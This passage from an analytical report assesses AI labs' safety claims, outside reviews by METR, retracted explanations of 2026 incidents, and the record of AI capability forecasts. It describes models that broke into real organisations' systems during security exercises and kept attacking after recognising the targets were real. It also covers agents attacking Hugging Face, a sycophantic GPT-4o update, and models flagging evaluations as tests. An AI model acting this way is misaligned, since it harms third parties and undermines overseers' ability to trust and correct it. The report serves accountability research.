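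and Anthropic has crossed it. Both speeds are within METR's range. Under the precautionary rule that Anthropic applied to biological weapons in 2025, being unable to rule out a crossing would have been enough to count as a yes.

Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that, on her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". That is reasonable if one takes the central estimate and credits AI with nearly all of the increase, but METR claimed only that AI was probably responsible for most of it.

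Greenblatt, although often critical of the labs, also underestimated the speed-up, predicting only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic put the figure at 1.5 or more in the system card for Opus 5.5. Since an outside critic with no shares to sell made a larger error in the same direction, Anthropic's August judgement could easily have been an honest mistake.

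Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to finish certain safety work by the time its models reach the threshold, including ambitious research on security and systematic assessments of how its models behave. Mowshowitz doubts that all of this work together would be enough. But as long as Anthropic says its models are below the threshold, it can also say the work is not yet due.

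### What reviewers may see and publish

METR has seen far more than the public. For the October 2025 review, it read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or its supporting documents. Anthropic completed a checklist confirming some of the assumptions METR's assessment would rely on, but METR could not publish the answers. For the March review, METR saw five passages that the public did not.

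Outside reviewers' access has not grown steadily, however. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In November, METR had extensive data on how Anthropic trains its models, as well as interviews with staff.

Anthropic could have vetoed the May and October reviews, but it vetoed neither and redacted nothing. Even an unused veto gives a reviewer who wants to publish a reason to soften the text. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was working on the May review, so readers would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared, and many would have assumed the worst.

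By November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its findings. The redactions did affect them, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic had given similar reasons for redacting, to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, but the redactions were small and METR considered them reasonable.

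The review with the best access became the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's explanation is believable, since details of how it speeds up its research would help competitors. Although Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely, including one the company can't have welcomed, readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

Cotra had argued against that arrangement in September, writing for herself, not for METR. She thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence. Scientists elsewhere would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could interpret the evidence for themselves. They could also tell which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

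In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

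METR's five agreements with Anthropic's ratings don't show whether it is independent, because if the ratings were all correct, an independent reviewer and a captured one would both have agreed with them. METR's criticisms are better evidence of independence, since a reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written that the company's report was far from adequate. Yet a reviewer that is frank about methods might still hesitate to tell a company whose staff it knows that its models are too dangerous to use, and METR has not yet faced a case that required it to say so.

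Outside review has also turned up facts that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three break-ins. It found the January break-in only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Gyges is probably right that METR could not stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but its reviews can make the company's mistakes harder to overlook.

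Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so.

### Google and OpenAI

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might operate without permission. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

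It also investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra, who worked on that investigation, thinks a careful reader of the published report can interpret it about as well as she can. Evidence about one incident reveals fewer trade secrets than evidence about how a lab does its research, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic.

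The three labs' frameworks require them to make different judgments. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached its "High" or "Critical" level in a field such as biology or cybersecurity, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind also has critical levels, and sets an alert threshold below each one to give itself time to prepare. Neither company's 2025 framework required it to publish regular overall ratings of catastrophic risk. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that no company's public claims adequately covered all the important questions about losing control of AI.

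Anthropic had published a risk rating of "very low" in February, so critics could point out when it changed its assessment in August. A lab that publishes no overall rating avoids that embarrassment, even if its models are just as dangerous and its evidence is just as weak.

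## Cases in which stated confidence proved misplaced

Reviewers more often find weak evidence than wrong conclusions, but some of the labs' public statements have turned out to be wrong. OpenAI released an update it had to withdraw and made a promise about safety research that it did not keep. Anthropic retracted its explanation of a series of security incidents. No published evidence shows that an investor, a board or a regulator asked for any of these statements. The best-documented case of outside pressure comes from the space shuttle programme.

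| Case | What the organisation said or implied | Time until it changed course | Outside pressure on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The update was ready for ChatGPT's users | Three days | None; OpenAI cites users' approval in tests |
| Superalignment, 2023 | A fifth of OpenAI's secured computing power would go to alignment research | Ten months, when OpenAI disbanded the team | None |
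| Anthropic's incidents, 2026 | The cause was closer to bad test set-up than to misaligned models | 41 days | None; Anthropic cites its own wish to disclose quickly |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model might be too easy to misuse | Nearly nine months | None |
| Space shuttle, 1986 | The chance of losing a shuttle was about 1 in 100,000 per flight | Only after an accident killed seven people | A contractor approved Challenger's launch to accommodate NASA |

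### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and did not proactively announce it, so it showed its confidence mainly by releasing the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that scores on the company's standard tests generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the new version of GPT-4o in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talk to each new model before release had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

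The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and it will then score better on a test based on ratings.

OpenAI mentions no deadline, and nobody outside the company seems to have needed the update by a particular date. Staff had to choose between good numbers and what OpenAI called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and they chose the numbers. The decision-makers gave the testers' doubts too little weight, but they knew of them, so this was not a case of uncertainty absorption.

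OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a mistake lasting a few days could affect a great many of them.

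Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's sycophancy clearly went against OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave and has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore told the public how it wanted the model to behave without checking before release whether it did.

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because users could see it, unlike an error in an estimate of catastrophic risk. The company has since committed to blocking a launch over its testers' doubts even when A/B test results are good. If it keeps that commitment, testers will no longer need quantitative evidence for their concerns to be taken seriously.

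### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI was confident about this budget, but in the same announcement it admitted that it had no solution for preventing a superintelligent AI from "going rogue".

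OpenAI knew how much computing power it had secured and could decide how to use it, which made that confidence seem reasonable. But ChatGPT was only seven months old, and the company could not know how badly it would want the same computers for something else.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Many readers probably expected a fifth of everything OpenAI ran. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or five a year if spread evenly. If the company's total use rose from 50 units in the first year to 400 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 10% to about 1%.

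The team does not seem to have received even the smaller amount. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that OpenAI never allocated it the promised computing power. They spoke anonymously, but Leike also complained publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had struggled to get enough. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could technically still spend the promised amount on other alignment work. Outsiders could not confirm that it had without seeing how it divides its computing power.

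The promise was aimed partly at new recruits, since the announcement also invited researchers to apply, and it may have been aimed at governments too. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had testified to the US Senate about the dangers of AI that May, and a large commitment to safety would have helped reassure legislators. But nobody has published evidence that a legislator or an investor asked for the promise, and those who made it may have intended to keep it.

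Anthropic said that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety work in one week of July 2026. This statement is less impressive than a promise of 20% but more reliable, because it describes computing power the company had already used.

### Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, so Anthropic was mostly blaming how people had set up the exercises.

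It had some evidence for this. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, and the models' written reasoning repeatedly described real systems as part of a simulation. But the same post contained evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then reasoned its way back to the view that the internet was not real.

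Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found all three incidents the next day and published its account six days later. The affected organisations needed the facts quickly, but not a verdict on the cause, and Anthropic could have left that question open. Anthropic also used the verdict to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's, which gave it a competitive reason to settle the question early. Nothing published shows that this reason affected the wording.

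Within a week, new evidence cast doubt on the verdict. On August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was allowed to do in the institute's tests. These actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection could not explain its actions.

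Anthropic corrected its July explanation in two steps. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic retracted the July explanation, writing that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what the model had said.

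Several experiments led to the retraction. In one, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its run and edited the information it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another, they showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This comparison is less well controlled, because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access.

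The experiments also weakened one of the reasons Anthropic gave in July for "cautious optimism", which was that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same run, it usually carried on, so the original stop may have been luck. However, in a simulated version of Mythos 5's exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

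### What Anthropic had said before the incidents

Anthropic's earlier documents hold up better than its July explanation, with one clear exception.

| Earlier statement | What came to light later | Was the statement wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026: Opus 4.6 sometimes takes risky actions without permission | Several models did the same kind of thing with worse results | No, but it gave little idea of how serious such actions could be |
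| February 2026: the risk from chemical and biological weapons is "very low" | A gap in safeguards that the report had not considered | Yes; Anthropic changed the rating to "low" |
| February and April 2026: the catastrophic risk from models' own harmful actions is "very low" | The incidents, none of them close to a catastrophe | Not shown, but Anthropic became less sure |
| July 2026: the incidents were mainly an operational failure | The experiments on Mythos 5 | Yes; Anthropic retracted it |
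| July 2026: the safeguards on released models would have blocked the behaviour | One safeguard would have blocked all three incidents and another two of the three | Mostly not |

Anthropic had warned about this type of behaviour in its system cards. NDTV reported in February that Opus 4.6 had sent unauthorised emails and aggressively collected authentication tokens, which give access to accounts. Another model, Claude Fable 5, had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in the incidents.

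The exception is the February rating for chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. In its February report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk.

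Staff later read 62 suspicious conversations and 30 others chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That does not show the original rating was right, because a rating is supposed to reflect what could happen, and Anthropic had given this one without knowing that a safeguard it relied on was off for thousands of people. It published the correction six months after the rating and four months after the gap closed. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

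The incidents also cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objected that the company had missed 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access. His underlying objection is a good one, but it overstates the failure, because the figure counts runs in which a model could have had access, not runs in which it did. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest of the three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident had gone unnoticed for even longer.

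Anthropic has since acknowledged that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Its earlier descriptions of monitoring focused on agents that write code inside the company. Those descriptions were not necessarily false, but a reader could have assumed that the monitoring covered more than it did.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some milder incidents and stated that they had "minimal real-world impact". That week the company also told Philadelphia's police that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to their website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on October 7, 81 days later. The website had marked it as spam,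 and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. "Minimal" was therefore a fair description, but the website's spam filter, rather than Anthropic, had kept the impact minimal.

Anthropic had been unusually careful in Haiku 4.5's system card about what its tests could show. In a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison quotes, the company declined to publish full results for three staged scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, murder or a frame-up. The model had often written that it was probably being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. The Jerusalem Post later reported Anthropic's claim that its models had scored perfectly on tests of this kind since Haiku 4.5. The false tip does not contradict that claim, because the model sent a form and did not blackmail anyone. But readers who heard only about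 the perfect scores would not have learned Anthropic's own reason for discounting them.

Anthropic briefed the White House about the October cases that involved government websites. It mentions only one outside influence on the text, a request from the affected organisations not to be named. It therefore gave less detail, which makes its verdict harder to check but no more confident.

### GPT-2 and the cost of a false alarm

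Labs can also be too worried. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, but released only a small version. OpenAI explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

OpenAI's evidence that GPT-2 could be misused was the quality of its text and a general knowledge of how people misuse the internet. It had no example of anyone using such a model to cause harm, which would have been hard to find for a new technology. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Two computer science graduates from Brown University had already built and published their own copy in August.

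OpenAI also had evidence by November that releasing the full GPT-2 model would add little danger. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version about half its size that OpenAI had released in August.

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and pointed out that other researchers could not check a danger in a model they did not have. The timing gives the accusation some support. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment. But no published document shows that OpenAI wrote its warning to impress investors, and the announcement would have impressed them without the warning.

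The best defence of OpenAI is that it admitted it might be wrong to withhold the full GPT-2 model. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Newspapers nevertheless described the model as "too dangerous to release", a good example of what Manski calls media overreach.

Caution can also be sensible even when the danger never appears. Suppose a nine-month delay costs researchers and customers $2 million, and there is a 3% chance that immediate release would lead to $100 million of harm. The expected harm is

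0.03 × $100 million = $3 million,

so the delay is worth its cost. Yet 97 times out of 100, the harm would not have occurred anyway, and the delay will look foolish afterwards. OpenAI could also release GPT-2 at any time, but it could never have taken the model back once people had copied it.

That defence is limited because the 3% is invented and OpenAI published no estimate of its own. The calculation also ignores that false alarms make later warnings less believable. Still, GPT-2 is weak evidence that labs overstate danger, because OpenAI expressed more doubt about its alarm than most labs now express about their reassurances. Its worry was also more premature than mistaken, since people later used more capable models for spam and fake news.

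### The shuttle programme

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

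The managers could point to 24 successful flights, but those flights were almost no help in choosing between the two figures. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was

0.99^24 ≈ 79%,

and if the managers were right, it was almost 100%. Other evidence favoured the engineers. Feynman described a safety officer who had studied about 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, or roughly 1 in 24. The officer thought that special care with parts and inspections might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

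NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. This loss rate of 1 in 68 flights is slightly worse than the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The chance of losing at least two shuttles over those flights would have been 39% at the engineers' figure and about one in a million at the managers' figure.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' number, without claiming to know which was right. Both closely resemble the explanations for AI labs. NASA may have wanted to convince the government of its perfection "to ensure the supply of funds", or the managers may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

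The evidence of pressure is much better for the decision to launch Challenger. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because the cold might cause the boosters' rubber seals to fail. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The commission concluded that the managers had done so "in order to accommodate a major customer". It could establish this because it questioned the participants under oath and obtained the engineers' charts.

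Nobody has investigated a confident statement by an AI lab this thoroughly, so the lack of evidence for outside pressure in the AI cases is only weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of what the public knows about their mistakes, and a lab writing its own account would have little reason to mention an impatient investor.

### Confident claims that held

The AI cases here are a biased sample, since people wrote about them because something went wrong. Suppose labs make 200 claims with 95% confidence and ten fail, as expected if the labs are well calibrated. If journalists cover eight of the failures but only four of the 190 claims that hold, readers will hear of 12 claims, two thirds of which failed. They would conclude that the labs were badly overconfident, even though 95% was the right level of confidence.

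Some confident claims held up. In July, Anthropic said that its released safeguards would have stopped the incidents, and its own later tests mostly supported this. It also said that it had seen no sign of a model pursuing goals of its own, and the longer investigation found none either. Meta correctly concluded that one of its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities, although the tests behind that conclusion were poor.

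In about a year up to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, too few to show how reliable its approval process was. If the April update was one of the five and the only bad one, the observed failure rate was 20%. The standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which is consistent with either an excellent process or a dreadful one.

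A claim can also turn out to be true and still have been overconfident. A NASA manager who announced before every launch that the shuttle would return safely would have been right 133 times out of 135. That record looks good if only right and wrong answers are counted, even though the manager's estimate of the risk was more than a thousand times too low.

Undetected failures bias the sample in the other direction. Anthropic searched its old test records, and a lab that never did so would have a cleaner public record. Counting reported incidents would therefore penalise the labs that search hardest for their own mistakes.

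A fairer study would choose its claims before anyone knew how they turned out. For example, researchers could take every safety verdict in the system cards from one year, write down what would count as a failure, and follow all of them for two years. Many verdicts would be too vague to score, and it would be useful to know what proportion. Forecasts with dates are the easiest claims to follow.

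## The record of companies' forecasts of AI capability

Outsiders can judge a lab's confidence better from its dated forecasts than from its claims that risk is low, because a dated forecast can publicly turn out wrong. Several forecasts by the heads of AI labs did not come true by the dates they gave. But Amodei's best-known missed forecast came true at his own company about a year late, and some independent forecasters greatly underestimated progress when it sped up in 2026.

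| Date | Speaker and audience | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Elon Musk, to The New York Times | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | Missed |
| April 2024 | Musk, to the head of Norway's wealth fund | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Missed |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, on his blog | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | Too vague to score |
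| January 2025 | Altman, in the same post | In 2025 "we may see" AI agents "join the workforce" | Too vague to score strictly |
| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House science office | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Open |
| March 10, 2025 | Amodei, to the Council on Foreign Relations | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | Late at Anthropic; not yet true of all new code |
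| October 2025 | Altman, on a livestream | An "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| December 2025 | Musk, as reported in the press | AGI at xAI, maybe as soon as 2026 | Open until the end of the year |
| March 2026 | Musk, on social media | AI surpasses human intelligence in roughly three years | Open |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, to investors | It could imminently reach its own threshold for AI-driven progress | Too vague to score |

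### Forecasts too vague to score

In January 2025, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he gave no date, as VentureBeat (2025) noted the next day. Time reports that OpenAI has long defined AGI as a system that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people can. Altman's statement was a claim about what OpenAI knew, not a forecast of when it would build AGI. Even if the company succeeds in 2028, outsiders would need to find out whether it used a method it already had in January 2025 before they could judge his claim.

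Two weeks after the post, rumours were spreading that OpenAI had already reached AGI. Altman had never given his followers a numerical forecast, but according to Fortune (2025), he told them to lower their expectations "100x".

Altman's remark about agents has a date but is hedged with "may". The full sentence, quoted by Windows Central, adds that the agents might "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed. That probably matches what most readers expected of 2025, but a forecast that something "may" happen isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen. A strict grader would also need to know how many companies Altman had in mind.

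Anthropic's most recent forecast describes a fairly specific event but gives no date. The company filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), it told investors that it could imminently reach the level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. It also warned that its data arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. The phrase "could imminently" is too vague to score for accuracy, but it probably carries less legal risk in a prospectus than a date would.

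### Late at one company, false for the industry

Amodei made his forecast about code to roughly 150 people in a hall and 350 online, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The latest date his forecast allowed was September 10, 2025, six months after he spoke. He did not say whose code he meant.

If he meant Anthropic's, he was right but late. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Self-Writing Code Drives First Profit* (2026), which suggests that it had not yet reached 90%. Europa Press reports a share above 90% for September. The milestone therefore probably arrived between 15 and 18 months after the forecast. Compared with the six months Amodei allowed, the overrun is between

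(15 − 6) / 6 = 150% and (18 − 6) / 6 = 200%.

If Amodei meant all new code, his forecast was still false in the autumn of 2026. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reports a survey by the software company JetBrains that put AI's share of new code at 47%. Amodei was answering a question about AI's effect on employment in general, which favours this wider reading.

Graders have disagreed about whether Amodei's forecast came true, even when they looked at the same company. Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* declared in June that it had, although the share at Anthropic was then 80% and 15 months had passed, rather than the six he had allowed. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed.

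How much the delay matters depends on who used the forecast. A student choosing a four-year computer science course in March 2025 would have learned more from Amodei than from someone who expected the change to take ten years. But a company that dismissed most of its programmers that September because of his forecast would have regretted it.

Musk's forecasts are harder to excuse as merely late, because he has pushed the date back by more time than has passed. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, lists his 2020 forecast and quotes a March 2024 post in which he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". In April 2024 he told the investor Nicolai Tangen much the same, according to Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. In December 2025 he gave a new date of 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon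 Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). By March 2026 he had agreed that roughly three years sounded about right, according to Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026).

Over two years, his expected date had therefore moved about four years later, from 2025 to 2029. He might reply that being smarter than any one person, reaching AGI and surpassing human intelligence are three different events. He gave no test for any of them, so he could always choose a definition that made his date correct.

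### A goal that OpenAI graded itself

OpenAI's forecast of an automated research intern is the only one in the table that came true on time. OpenAI announced on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". By "intern" it meant a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

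OpenAI published figures that count against a generous reading. When its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. This fits the definition, since an intern works under direction, but how much direction is too much remains unclear. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Brown is not neutral, but he knows the work better than most outside critics.

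A company's goal is also easier to meet than a forecast about the world. OpenAI could assign staff to its goal and decide which tasks counted. OpenAI also expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That will be a stronger test, because outsiders should by then be able to see whether its models are improving much faster.

### What Anthropic told the White House

In early March 2025, Anthropic gave two audiences different dates for nearly the same event. On March 6, Anthropic (2025) wrote in policy recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, about 19 to 24 months away. It defined powerful AI partly as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines" and can use every interface available to a person doing digital work.

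Four days later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "another two years, three years, maybe four years". He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" and added that progress might stop within months. The government had received a forecast with no probability attached and a window of about six months, which ended roughly where the two-year window he gave the council began.

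Anthropic's submission to the government cites Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as the source for its date. Amodei wrote there that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. In an example of uncertainty absorption, the company changed "could" to "expect" and left out the possible delay.

The White House had asked for ideas for an AI plan, but nothing published shows that it asked for a date, so Anthropic's forecast doesn't show that the White House wanted certainty. Anthropic was trying to persuade officials to act quickly, and a near date made its recommendations look more urgent. Amodei was also speaking off the cuff at the council, so his "two years, three years, maybe four years" may have been looser than a written forecast.

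The forecast to the White House has a deadline of about the end of March 2027. Its definition is specific enough for people to debate whether the evidence meets it, although they will need to agree on how many disciplines count as "most".

### Scoring confidence

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

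| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Suppose an event has a 60% chance. Someone who says 60% can expect a score of

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24,

while someone who says 95% can expect

0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.36.

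Almost none of the forecasts in the first table came with a probability, so a grader has to supply one. Amodei's forecast about code gets an error score of 0.64 if "I think we'll be there" meant 80%, but only 0.36 if it meant 60%. The exception is his forecast about Nobel-level AI, which he gave a probability of 70% to 80%. It will score between 0.04 and 0.09 if such AI arrives by March 2029, and between 0.49 and 0.64 if it doesn't.

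The score also depends on which deadline the grader checks. Suppose that in March 2025 two people had forecast when AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code. The bold forecaster gave it an 80% chance by September 2025 and 95% by September 2026. The cautious forecaster gave it 5% and 20% for the same dates.

| Forecaster | September 2025 (had not happened) | September 2026 (had happened) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
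| Bold | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 0.6425 |
| Cautious | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.6425 |

The bold forecaster and the cautious one tie. A journalist who checked only one date would have accused the bold forecaster of hype, if it was the first date, or the cautious one of having no idea what was coming, if it was the second. A lab that gave probabilities for several dates would make it harder for anyone, including itself, to cherry-pick in this way.

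Whether a forecast is judged right or wrong depends on what the grader counts. AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed a 2016 prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but not his prediction, since hospitals can hire more radiologists even if software reads scans better.

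### Forecasts that were too slow

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, doesn't sell AI models. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts several times, in both directions.

| Published | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding arrives three to five years later than in the previous model |
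| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the first revision partly to lower expectations about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. That assumption later proved to be the weak point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates forward again. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods and evidence had improved. They made their largest revision of the year less than three months later.

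The November revision followed METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the revision, gives more of METR's figures. A combined score on many tests had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025, and by about 29 points a year after it. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. AI alone had then raised the pace to

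1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, admit that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast scores at least

(1 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.92,

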